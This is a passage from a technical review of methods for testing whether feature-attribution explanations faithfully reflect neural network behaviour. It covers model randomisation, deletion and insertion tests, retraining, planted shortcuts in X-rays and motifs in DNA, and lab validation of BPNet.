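A user can test an explanation without knowing the right answer or relying on an expert's opinion. One way is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. Another is to remove the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the prediction changes.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heat maps before and after. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change greatly. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised them. If a heat map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real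 or shuffled diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map whatever the weights were. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the ranking of signed scores lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image remains visible. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, which uses no model.

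A method that fails this test is no use for finding shortcuts, because its maps would look the same for a model that uses the lung edge and one that uses the chest drain. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model's weights in some way, and such a map could still mark the wrong region.

Whether an explanation method fails a test depends partly on the images. *Sanity Checks* mostly used pictures with one main object, while *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a modified test on images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed by highlighting the correct object for each network.

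### Removing the evidence

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the two best-known perturbation tests for images. In the deletion test, the user replaces pixels with a constant value, starting with those that the heat map ranks highest, and records the model's probability for its original answer after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early and the area under the curve should be small. With $n$ steps, and $f_k$ for the probability after $k$ of them, the area is

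$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and the user divides the image into five regions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that covering the regions lowers the probability by 0.40, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0 respectively, whatever else the user has covered. A perfect heat map ranks the regions in that order.

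| Regions covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-map order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Random order (average) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Worst possible order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The area of 0.30 means little unless it is compared with the chance level of 0.50, which comes from covering regions in random order. Here 0.30 is the best score any ranking could get. If random order also gave 0.30 on another image, the same score would show that the map carried no information.

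In the insertion test, the user starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the regions, most important first, so a large area under the probability curve is good. With the same grey fill, the probability in the example goes from 0.10 to 0.50, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90, which gives an area of 0.70. Insertion tests whether the top regions are enough without the rest of the image, whereas deletion tests whether the model needs them when the rest is present. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion also favours sharp maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones.

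DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a similar pair of scores for text, where the explanation *r* is a set of words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the words should hurt the prediction. Low sufficiency is good, because the words alone should nearly reproduce it.

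The two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Take a gene with two redundant binding sites, as in the earlier toy model, and a third site that acts independently:

$$f = 0.6\,\min(1,\ x_1 + x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$$

With all three sites intact, the model outputs 1. One explanation names only site 1 and another names only site 3. Site 1 alone gives 0.6, so its sufficiency score is 0.4, but removing it leaves the output at 1, so its comprehensiveness is 0. Site 3 alone gives 0.4, so its sufficiency score is 0.6, and removing it lowers the output to 0.6, so its comprehensiveness is 0.4. Site 1 has the better (lower) sufficiency score, and site 3 has the better (higher) comprehensiveness score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness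 and infidelity, a third score that measures how well the attributions predict the size of the change in output.

DeYoung and colleagues also gave words random scores as a baseline. In one of their datasets, the task was to read a report of a clinical trial and decide whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not changed some outcome. Attention weights agreed well with the passages that people had marked as evidence, scoring 0.506 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while random scores got 0.014. But removing the words with high attention slightly raised the model's probability instead of lowering it, by 0.002 on average, against 0.001 for random words. The attention weights were therefore plausible but, on this test, no more faithful than chance. The network was also poor at the task, so it may not have been making much use of the evidence.

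### Strange inputs

When a user covers part of a chest X-ray with a grey square and the predicted probability falls, the model may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to an image unlike anything in its training data. The fill can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that restoring an oval region on a plain background may lead a network to predict "balloon". Blanking out letters of DNA raises the same objection.

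Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour, their network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the removed information accounts for only about 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost.

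The practice has hardly changed. The deletion tests in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* (2026) still fill removed pixels with the dataset's average colour.

### Realistic fills and blank images

One reply to the objection is to replace the removed pixels with something more natural. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. They find that this makes the results depend less on whether the user removes the most or the least important pixels first. It also avoids retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

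A generative model could fill the patch more realistically, but the user would have less control over what replaces the evidence. The model might redraw the edge of the collapsed lung or add a new abnormality. Realistic fills can also differ from the baseline the explanation used. If integrated gradients measured each pixel's contribution relative to black, a test that replaces pixels with a blur measures something slightly different.

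A check that takes much less computation is to run the model once on a completely masked input. In the worked example, the fully grey image scored 0.10, which left plenty of room for the curve to fall. If it had scored 0.80, covering regions in the order given by even a perfect map could have lowered the probability by only 0.10 over the whole test, provided that the probability never fell below the blank score along the way. A blank image can easily score that high, because a network that chooses between three diagnoses usually returns three probabilities that add up to 1, whatever the image. The check can expose a bad fill but cannot repair it, and a sensible answer for a blank image doesn't guarantee sensible answers for half-covered ones.

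### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into a test called remove-and-retrain. They replaced the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest in every training and test image, trained new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. Because the new networks were trained on images altered in the same way, the altered test images were no longer unlike their training data. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the method had found informative pixels. If there is no drop, the pixels may have been unimportant, or the remaining pixels may contain the same information.

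In this test, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of the image did much better.

The drawback is that the test examines new networks instead of the one being explained. Suppose a heat map faithfully marks the chest drain because the original model relies on it. The developer then removes the drain from every image and trains a new network. If that network learns to use the lung edge and is just as accurate, the faithful map fails the test.

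An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to support retraining has the same problem. Only four of its 16 features carried the signal, and Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, which they took as an error in the test. With retraining, accuracy held until they started removing the four signal features. But all 16 features also shared a common source of noise, and the best linear model uses the other 12 to cancel it out, so the original model did depend on them. Retraining correctly showed which features carried information about the label, but not which features the original model used.

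Retraining can also mislead because the shape or position of the removed region can reveal the answer. Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, the user blanks it out, and the retrained network infers the answer from the position of the blank. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. A grey streak in the shape of a chest drain would reveal the drain in the same way.

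Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another leak. Users normally remove the pixels with the highest scores and leave those with large negative scores, which are often part of the object and can let a new network learn to recognise it. Cai and colleagues propose keeping only the top-ranked pixels, then retraining just the network's final layer on a tenth of the data, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the other layers stay fixed, the test also stays closer to the original model.

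In their version of the test, integrated gradients did better than plain gradients on all three small image datasets, after doing worse than random in the original test. They count this as evidence for the new test because theory predicts that integrated gradients should do better. That argument is weak if the test is meant to find out whether the theory holds for real networks. Integrated gradients also performed close to random on one large transformer, an attention-based network.

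### Breast MRI: two ways to get the wrong ranking

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They compared seven kinds of heat map on 116 test scans and found two pitfalls.

The results depended partly on how the patches were removed. Replacing them with an extreme black value gave a deletion area of 0.355 for random order and 0.347 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better, so Grad-CAM did hardly any better than chance. Attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's computation instead of painting over it, gave 0.512 for random order and 0.336 for Grad-CAM. Both tests used the same heat maps. The black fill probably damaged the image so much that it hid any effect of the order in which patches were removed.

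Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled fill, but a less extreme colour also helped a lot. Their "black" was far outside the brightness range of the real scans. When the fill was instead the darkest value in each scan, random order scored 0.476 and Grad-CAM 0.323. A user of the black fill would have seen that something was wrong by comparing against random order, whereas the 0.347 by itself looks like a good score.

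The other pitfall was comparing class-specific maps with class-agnostic ones. Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each diagnosis, such as "malignant" or "benign", whereas raw attention gives the same map for all of them. The deletion test tracks the probability of one diagnosis, so it favours maps made for that diagnosis. Grad-CAM's area was 0.336, which is better than the 0.407 for last-layer attention because lower is better. But when Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses to make it class-agnostic too, its area rose to 0.475, worse than attention's.

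The averaged version also handles negative gradients differently, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of making the map class-specific. A doctor who wants to know why the model predicted "malignant" still has good reason to prefer the class-specific map. But the comparison does show that Grad-CAM's lead is not evidence that gradients are generally more faithful than attention. The model classified only 57% of test scans correctly, so the rankings may not hold for more accurate models.

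### Brain MRI: better overlap without better faithfulness

Some developers try to improve heat maps during training. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that rewards a network when flipping or cropping a scan flips or crops the scan's Grad-CAM map in the same way. They trained networks with and without this reward to recognise three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but the training did not use the outlines.

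Akter and colleagues measured overlap with the pointing game, the percentage of images where the highest-scoring point on the map falls inside the tumour. They also ran deletion and insertion tests, and a region-removal test that deletes whole patches of similar pixels.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | higher |
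| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | higher |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

The maps overlapped the tumours more, but their results improved on one faithfulness test, got worse on another and stayed the same on a third. Someone who had measured only overlap would have reported that the explanations had improved.

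A faithful heatmap can score low on overlap with the tumour, because the network may also use other parts of the image, which the map should then highlight. Earlier work on this dataset showed that the tumour type can be predicted from those other parts, partly because of how the slices were chosen. For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate, yet the hottest point on the map fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. We can't tell from these figures whether the networks used other tissue or Grad-CAM marked the wrong place.

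The changes in faithfulness are small. Insertion and deletion each moved by 0.05, while the scores varied by 0.06 or 0.07 between the five patient groups, and Akter and colleagues trained with only one random seed. The two columns also describe different networks. If consistency training only made the network more confident on partly covered scans, both areas would rise without any change in how faithful the maps were. The study therefore shows that overlap can clearly improve without a clear gain in faithfulness, but not that consistency training harms faithfulness.

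### How far the tests agree

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present LATEC, the largest comparison of these measures. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. They checked whether the 11 faithfulness metrics gave each method similar ranks. On images, the ranks were significantly closer together than random ranks in only 44% of cases.

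The metrics never agreed on occlusion and always agreed on expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. One attention-based method ranked first of 17 on the deletion test with Rong and colleagues' realistic fill, but last on sufficiency. The metrics disagreed about as much for every dataset and type of network, so one unusual model is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

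Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting the average rank and the spread. This protects against choosing a metric because it gives good results, but an average is hard to interpret when the metrics measure different things. Sarpong and Commey note that some evaluations count completeness as a measure of faithfulness, though integrated gradients satisfies it by design.

A metric also becomes weaker evidence once someone optimises for it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce heat maps with the largest possible insertion area, so the maps' high insertion scores show that the training worked. The maps also passed the randomisation test, which is more informative because they were not trained to pass it.

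Shanklin and colleagues argue that the term "faithful" leaves several choices open, including which altered inputs to compare and what counts as a good response, and that the intended use should decide them. For a developer who suspects that a model relies on chest drains, a suitable test is deletion, which removes the drain from the image, fills the gap realistically and leaves everything else unchanged. A biologist who wants the shortest piece of DNA that will still switch on a gene should use a sufficiency test, which checks whether a piece is enough on its own.

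## What can serve as ground truth, and what does each kind prove?

Perturbation tests often disagree, so many researchers compare explanations with a known answer, or ground truth. This might be a list of the letters that belong to a DNA motif, or a radiologist's outline of the disease on an X-ray. The comparison assumes that the model relies on the feature in the answer and that the explanation method correctly identifies what the model relies on. If an explanation misses the feature, at least one assumption is false, but the comparison doesn't show which. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of couldn't separate errors by the model, errors by the attribution method and side effects of altering the data.

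A match is also ambiguous. If Model B relies on the chest drain but an unfaithful heat map marks the lung edge, the map matches the radiologist's annotation and gets a perfect score.

Sometimes the model is clearly at fault. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* tested five genomic language models, large networks pretrained on DNA, on 650 designed sequences. The models' scores correlated with the proportion of As and Ts in each sequence (0.78 to 0.96) and did not properly account for the positions of regulatory elements. Two of the models scored elements in the wrong positions higher than elements in the right ones. A faithful explanation of such a model would credit As and Ts throughout the sequence, and a benchmark based on known elements would count that explanation as a failure.

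To test the explanation method alone, a researcher has to know what rule the model follows.

### Networks with weights set by hand

A network trained on artificial data may not learn the intended rule. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label. The trained network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that treated the central objects as ground truth would have penalised a faithful map for leaving them out.

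They therefore set a network's weights by hand. It reports which of several colours covers the most pixels, and it recognises a colour (*R*, *G*, *B*) with a detector:

$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\ I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

Each *I* is 1 if the pixel has the right value for that component and 0 otherwise, so *C* is 1 only when all three match. Later layers count the matches for each colour. All pixels of a given colour have the same influence, so a correct map must give them the same score. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive scores and others negative ones, even when they had similar colours and were close together.

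Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, used the same approach with convolutional networks and transformers and found other errors. Maps highlighted every copy of an object when only some copies affected the output. The maps also failed to show when an image belonged to a class because something was absent. This could matter for a collapsed lung, where one sign is the absence of normal lung markings beyond the lung edge.

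These errors must come from the explanation methods, because the networks' rules are known. But a hand-built network is much tidier than a trained one, so a method that works on the first may not work on the second. Zhang and colleagues treat their test as a sanity check. One failure shows that a method isn't reliable for every network of that type, but a pass proves nothing about the other networks.

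### Planted motifs

Genomics benchmarks usually plant motifs in artificial DNA and train a network to detect them. The simplest insert a motif at a random place among random letters. In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) wanted test data that looked more like a real genome. They took 400-letter stretches of DNA that are accessible (open to binding by proteins) in one cell type, and a comparison set of stretches accessible only in other cell types.

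Software located the motifs in both sets. Prakash and colleagues then shuffled each accessible sequence, which scrambled any motif the software had missed, and put the known motifs back in their original positions. For the comparison sequences, they inserted each sequence's own motifs into a background made by shuffling accessible sequences. Both sets therefore had similar proportions of each letter, and the network had to learn which combinations and positions of motifs mattered.

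They trained two networks for each of five cell types and compared 19 explanation algorithms by how well they ranked letters inside motifs above other letters. DeepLIFT tended to do best, followed by in silico mutagenesis. Methods based on Grad-CAM did poorly, although one of them had done well on an easier benchmark where the network only had to detect a single short motif. Grad-CAM gives each learned pattern one weight for the whole sequence, so it can't show that a motif matters only at the centre or only beside another motif.

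Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient × input, the method it was designed to improve on. Taking 20 steps instead of 10 barely changed the results, so too few steps was not the reason. Prakash and colleagues suspect the problem is the straight path from the baseline to the real sequence, which passes through mixtures of letters that the network never saw in training. They found that the network's output could move further from its final value along this path. Gradient × input is unaffected because it uses only the gradient at the real sequence. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, a study of how cells cut and rejoin RNA, proposes curved paths to avoid the problem.

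The result for in silico mutagenesis is harder to interpret. Changing one letter may not be enough to disrupt a motif, which would be a limitation of the method. But Prakash and colleagues also suggest that some planted motifs may lack the surrounding features that make them matter, in which case their low mutagenesis scores are correct. The networks had AUCs between 0.767 and 0.845, so they may well not have used some of the motifs. Mutagenesis would then score worse on the benchmark for describing the networks correctly.

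### Planted rules

A motif's effect can depend on other motifs, so finding the motifs only partly explains a prediction. *Beyond Motif Localization*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests five attribution methods on artificial DNA generated from known rules about the order, spacing and combination of motifs. Its Grammar Satisfiability Score measures whether the signs of the attributions satisfy the Boolean rule (one built from "and", "or" and "not") used to generate the data.

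For example, suppose the rule is "motif A and not motif B", and a sequence contains both. The attributions should be positive for A, which supports the label, and negative for B, which rules it out. A map with large positive scores on both motifs highlights the right letters but gives B the wrong sign.

The methods often located motifs well but did poorly on the logic when a rule required several motifs together or made a motif's effect depend on its context. This is partly because they give each letter a single score. Integrated gradients, for example, gave identical scores for the redundant and joint toy models. The network may also have reached its answers without learning the intended rule, which would lower the logic score of even a faithful map. But the maps kept much of their structure as the network's weights were progressively randomised, so some of that structure can't have come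 from what the network learned.

Pooling many sequences may reveal more than reading one map at a time. *BaGGLS* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise the REST motif, which has two parts with a set order and spacing. The method averages attribution sizes within each motif, then fits a statistical model across all the sequences to look for motifs that act together. It passes the test if the planted pair appears among the 20 strongest effects. *Uncovering motif interactions from convolutional-attention networks for genomics* supports pooling, because attention weights read one sequence at a time gave many false positives on synthetic data, whatever the network's design.

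### Planted variants in real genomes

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from over half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health database. Many variants are linked to height, but neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so it is often unclear which one is responsible. They therefore added 400 artificial variants to the real data, designed to correlate weakly with measured height.

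A person can have zero, one or two copies of a variant. For 100 of the artificial variants, each copy changed height by about the same amount (additive). For another 100, one copy had the full effect (dominant), and for another 100, there was an effect only if a person had two copies (recessive). The last 100 formed 50 pairs whose members had almost no effect alone but changed height in combination.

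Recall is the share of planted variants that a method ranks in the top 1% of all variants. A random ranking would get about 0.01. The table also shows precision, explained below, and how much a typical variant's score varied between ten separately trained networks, as a fraction of its average score.

| Method | Additive recall | Dominant recall | Recessive recall | Paired recall | Precision | Variation |
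|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients between the baseline and the input. Smoothed integrated gradients averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input. Smoothing improved Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT by similar amounts. A standard linear analysis, which tests one variant at a time, found 83% of the dominant variants but none of the recessive or paired ones.

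Plain gradients did surprisingly well, possibly because of the baseline. Reynolds and Pan used the most common form of each variant as the baseline and averaged the size of the scores over everyone. Only 10–14% of people carried a given dominant variant. For everyone else, the input at that variant matched the baseline, so integrated gradients gave it a score of 0 however sensitive the network was to it. Adding noise moves the input away from the baseline, which may be why smoothing helped so much. If so, the low recall came largely from how the scores were pooled, and each person's scores may have been faithful.

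To estimate precision, Reynolds and Pan trained another network with one decoy for each real variant. They made the decoys by shuffling genotypes between people, which keeps each variant's frequency but breaks its link with height. They assumed that useless real variants reach the top of the ranking as often as decoys do:

$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{\text{decoys in the top } k}{\text{real variants in the top } k}$$

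About 900 of the 11,703 variants that plain gradients ranked highest were decoys, compared with about 2,200 for integrated gradients. But Reynolds and Pan acknowledge that the decoys do not reproduce all the correlations between real variants. This measure also counts a real variant as a success when it predicts height only because it is inherited with another variant that affects height.

The variation between networks does not measure faithfulness either. Two networks can make similar predictions from different variants, and faithful explanations should then differ.

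The low recall for paired variants could be due to the methods or the network. All the methods found about 20% of the paired variants, with or without smoothing, which suggests that the network had learned only some of the pairs. But the methods all rely on similar information about the network, so they could share a weakness. Changing the planted variants and checking whether the predictions changed would help distinguish these explanations.

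### Laboratory mutagenesis

Biologists can also make the mutations that in silico mutagenesis simulates. *Saturation mutagenesis* tests every possible single-letter change to a piece of DNA. A 500-letter piece has 1,500 such variants, so laboratories make them in bulk and test them together in a parallel reporter assay, as *Basset* describes.

In a typical assay, researchers attach each variant to a reporter gene, whose activity is easy to measure, and label it with a short DNA barcode. They put the mixture into cells, then count how often each barcode appears in the RNA that the cells produce and in the DNA they received. The ratio shows how active the reporter gene was per copy of DNA. In its simplest form, the effect of a variant *v* is

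$$\text{effect}_v = \log_2\frac{\text{RNA}_v}{\text{DNA}_v} - \log_2\frac{\text{RNA}_{\text{ref}}}{\text{DNA}_{\text{ref}}}$$

where "ref" is the unchanged sequence. A variant that halves the activity scores −1.

*Single-cell spatial multi-omics and deep learning dissect enhancer-driven gene regulatory networks* uses such data to check DeepLiver, a network trained on liver DNA. It correlates predicted and measured effects for six enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. *Cross-species analysis of enhancer logic using deep learning* makes a similar comparison for one enhancer of the gene *IRF4*.

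Good agreement between prediction and assay in these studies is evidence that the model is right about biology. It is weak evidence about the explanation method, because in silico mutagenesis only computes the model's own predictions. If the prediction and the assay disagree, the error is in the model or the measurement.

For other attribution methods, the assay tests the model and the method together, and it may measure something different from what the method measures. When two binding sites are redundant, mutating one has no effect in the laboratory. Integrated gradients credits both sites, so it would look wrong even if the model and its attributions were correct. The assay also usually tests DNA away from its normal place in the genome, and a letter that matters in one type of cell may not matter in another.

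### Planted shortcuts in medical images

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a medical benchmark and then check that the model uses it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and to assess arthritis from knee X-rays. For the hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background.

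To check what each network had learned, they took images that it didn't classify as "pre-puberty", added the tag, and measured how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". They called a network a shortcut model if this happened more than 85% of the time, and a normal model if it happened less than 10% of the time for every planted signal. This test provides much stronger ground truth than a planted feature alone. It doesn't prove that a shortcut model ignores the bones completely, yet the heat map they treat as ideal marks only the tag.

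They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for unrelated photographs. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
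| Shortcut model's map against normal model's map, for untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when the model did not. Someone who saw a highlighted tag could therefore reject a sound model. Guided backpropagation had the highest score in the top row, but its maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomised. A method that mostly traces edges will highlight a tag because the tag has sharp edges, whether or not the model relies on it.

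The bottom row covers users who don't suspect the tag and look only at ordinary images. Apart from guided backpropagation, the methods gave fairly different maps for the two models. But a hospital usually has only one model, so it would have no second map for comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't point to a tag. The methods struggled to reveal the blurred background even when the user knew to look for it. Adebayo and colleagues say this agrees with *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which also used datasets altered to create known answers.

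In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The median rating for a shortcut model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been told about possible shortcuts and were using TCAV. TCAV tests whether a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes, so it is most useful to someone who already suspects a particular shortcut.

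*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers another way to measure whether explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut, and reaches more favorable conclusions about some methods. But a measurable difference between two models' explanations is useful only if someone looking at one explanation would notice that something is wrong.

### Expert outlines

A radiologist's outline, or mask, shows where the disease is. If a heat map falls inside it, the model and the explanation method together have located the disease, which is useful for directing a doctor's attention. But this overlap does not show that the model used that area to make its prediction. Useful evidence can also lie outside the outline, as with the brain tumours. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues' map of a butterfly also highlighted the leaf it was on.

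An outline also can't show which feature inside it affected the prediction. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises squares, which might use the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners. Similarly, part of a chest drain may lie inside the outline of a collapsed lung, and a map that marks the drain there would count as correct. A map that falls outside the outline is a good reason to investigate, for instance with a deletion test, but doesn't by itself show that either the model or the map is wrong.

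### What each comparison tests

| Ground truth | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set by hand | The explanation method alone | Trained networks may behave differently |
| Planted motifs | Whether the network learned the motifs and the method found them | A faithful method loses marks if the network ignores a motif |
| Planted rules | Whether the network learned the rule and the attributions reflect it | One score per letter may not be able to express the rule |
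| Planted variants | Whether the network learned weak effects and the method ranked them highly | Pooling scores over people can hide rare variants |
| Laboratory mutagenesis | With in silico mutagenesis, the model against biology; with other methods, the model and method together | An attribution may not be meant to predict the effect of one mutation |
| Planted shortcuts, with a check that the model uses them | Mainly the explanation method | Finding a visible tag doesn't mean a method can find a subtle or unsuspected shortcut |
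| Expert outlines | Whether the model and method together point to the disease | The model may use something else inside the outline, or useful evidence outside it |

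## Do explanations of DNA models recover real binding sites?

Unlike in a benchmark with planted motifs, nobody knows all the binding sites in real DNA, so the strongest test of an explanation is to use it to predict something new and check the prediction in the laboratory. The clearest success is BPNet, a network that predicts where transcription factors bind in mouse stem cells.

### BPNet and the spacing of motifs

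Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, measured the binding of four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) at each letter of the DNA. They trained a neural network, BPNet, to predict these measurements from 1,000-letter DNA sequences. On chromosomes not used in training, BPNet located the peaks of binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did.

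They then used DeepLIFT to score how much each letter contributed to the predicted binding. The software TF-MoDISco collected the high-scoring stretches from across the genome, lined up similar ones and averaged each group into a motif. The results included well-known motifs for Sox2 and Klf4, as well as motifs for Zic3 and Esrrb, two proteins that the training data did not cover. Further binding experiments confirmed both of these motifs.

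To learn how motifs work together, Avsec and colleagues ran experiments on the model. They put motif A into random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted binding peak, $h_A$. They then added motif B at a distance of *d* letters and recorded the new height of the peak at A:

$$\text{effect of B on A at distance } d = \frac{h_{AB}(d)}{h_A}$$

A value of 2 means B doubles the predicted binding at A. A nearby Sox2 motif raised the predicted binding of Nanog, but a Nanog motif did not raise the predicted binding of Sox2. BPNet was given no information about the shape of DNA, yet the effect on Nanog also rose and fell with distance, peaking about every 10.5 letters. This is one full turn of the DNA helix, so motifs at these distances lie on the same side of the molecule.

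Avsec and colleagues tested the model in living cells at one region that contains both motifs. They used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to change two letters in either the Sox2 or the Nanog motif. The results all matched BPNet's predictions. Breaking the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 binding there, almost eliminated Nanog binding close by, and reduced Nanog binding at the Nanog motif. Breaking the Nanog motif removed Nanog binding there and reduced it in the surrounding DNA, but left Sox2 binding unchanged.

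The experiment confirmed the one-way effect of Sox2 on Nanog at a region the team had chosen because it showed the pattern. It did not test the 10.5-letter rule directly, because nobody moved a motif to a different distance. The main support for that rule is that Nanog motifs in the mouse genome tend to lie at multiples of about 10.5 letters from each other, though the team used BPNet's own attributions to locate those motifs. *MEPP* (2022) used a different method, based on motif enrichment, and found a similar spacing of about 10 letters between Sox2 motifs and bound Nanog motifs.

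Dalal, McAnany and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*, did vary the distance between motifs. They trained a BPNet model on data from another type of mouse stem cell. The model predicted that a motif for the protein TFAP2C increases the binding of another protein, TEAD4, by more than 2.5 times when the two proteins' motifs are close together, and by less when they are further apart.

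Dalal and colleagues changed the distance between motifs at three enhancers and measured the activity of a reporter gene. At one enhancer, moving the motifs from 20 to 60 letters apart lowered the activity. At the other two, moving them closer together raised it. When they made the 20-to-60 change in the cells' own DNA, TEAD4 binding also fell.

In another test, a weak double TEAD4 motif replaced a single one. BPNet predicted less binding, but the reporter's activity rose about 1.9-fold. This doesn't contradict the model, which predicts binding rather than activity, but it shows that users can't infer one from the other.

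In both studies, attributions found the motifs, but most of the rules for how the motifs interact came from running the model on altered DNA. The laboratory results are therefore stronger evidence for the model than for DeepLIFT. The two teams also share members, and each tested a handful of regions that it had selected, so their work shows that explanations can lead to real discoveries but not how often they do.

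### An audit of common practice

In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) looked at how researchers usually check explanations. They searched for papers from 2010 to 2025 and used a language model to extract details from the 3,575 they found. One of the three researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the extracted answers.

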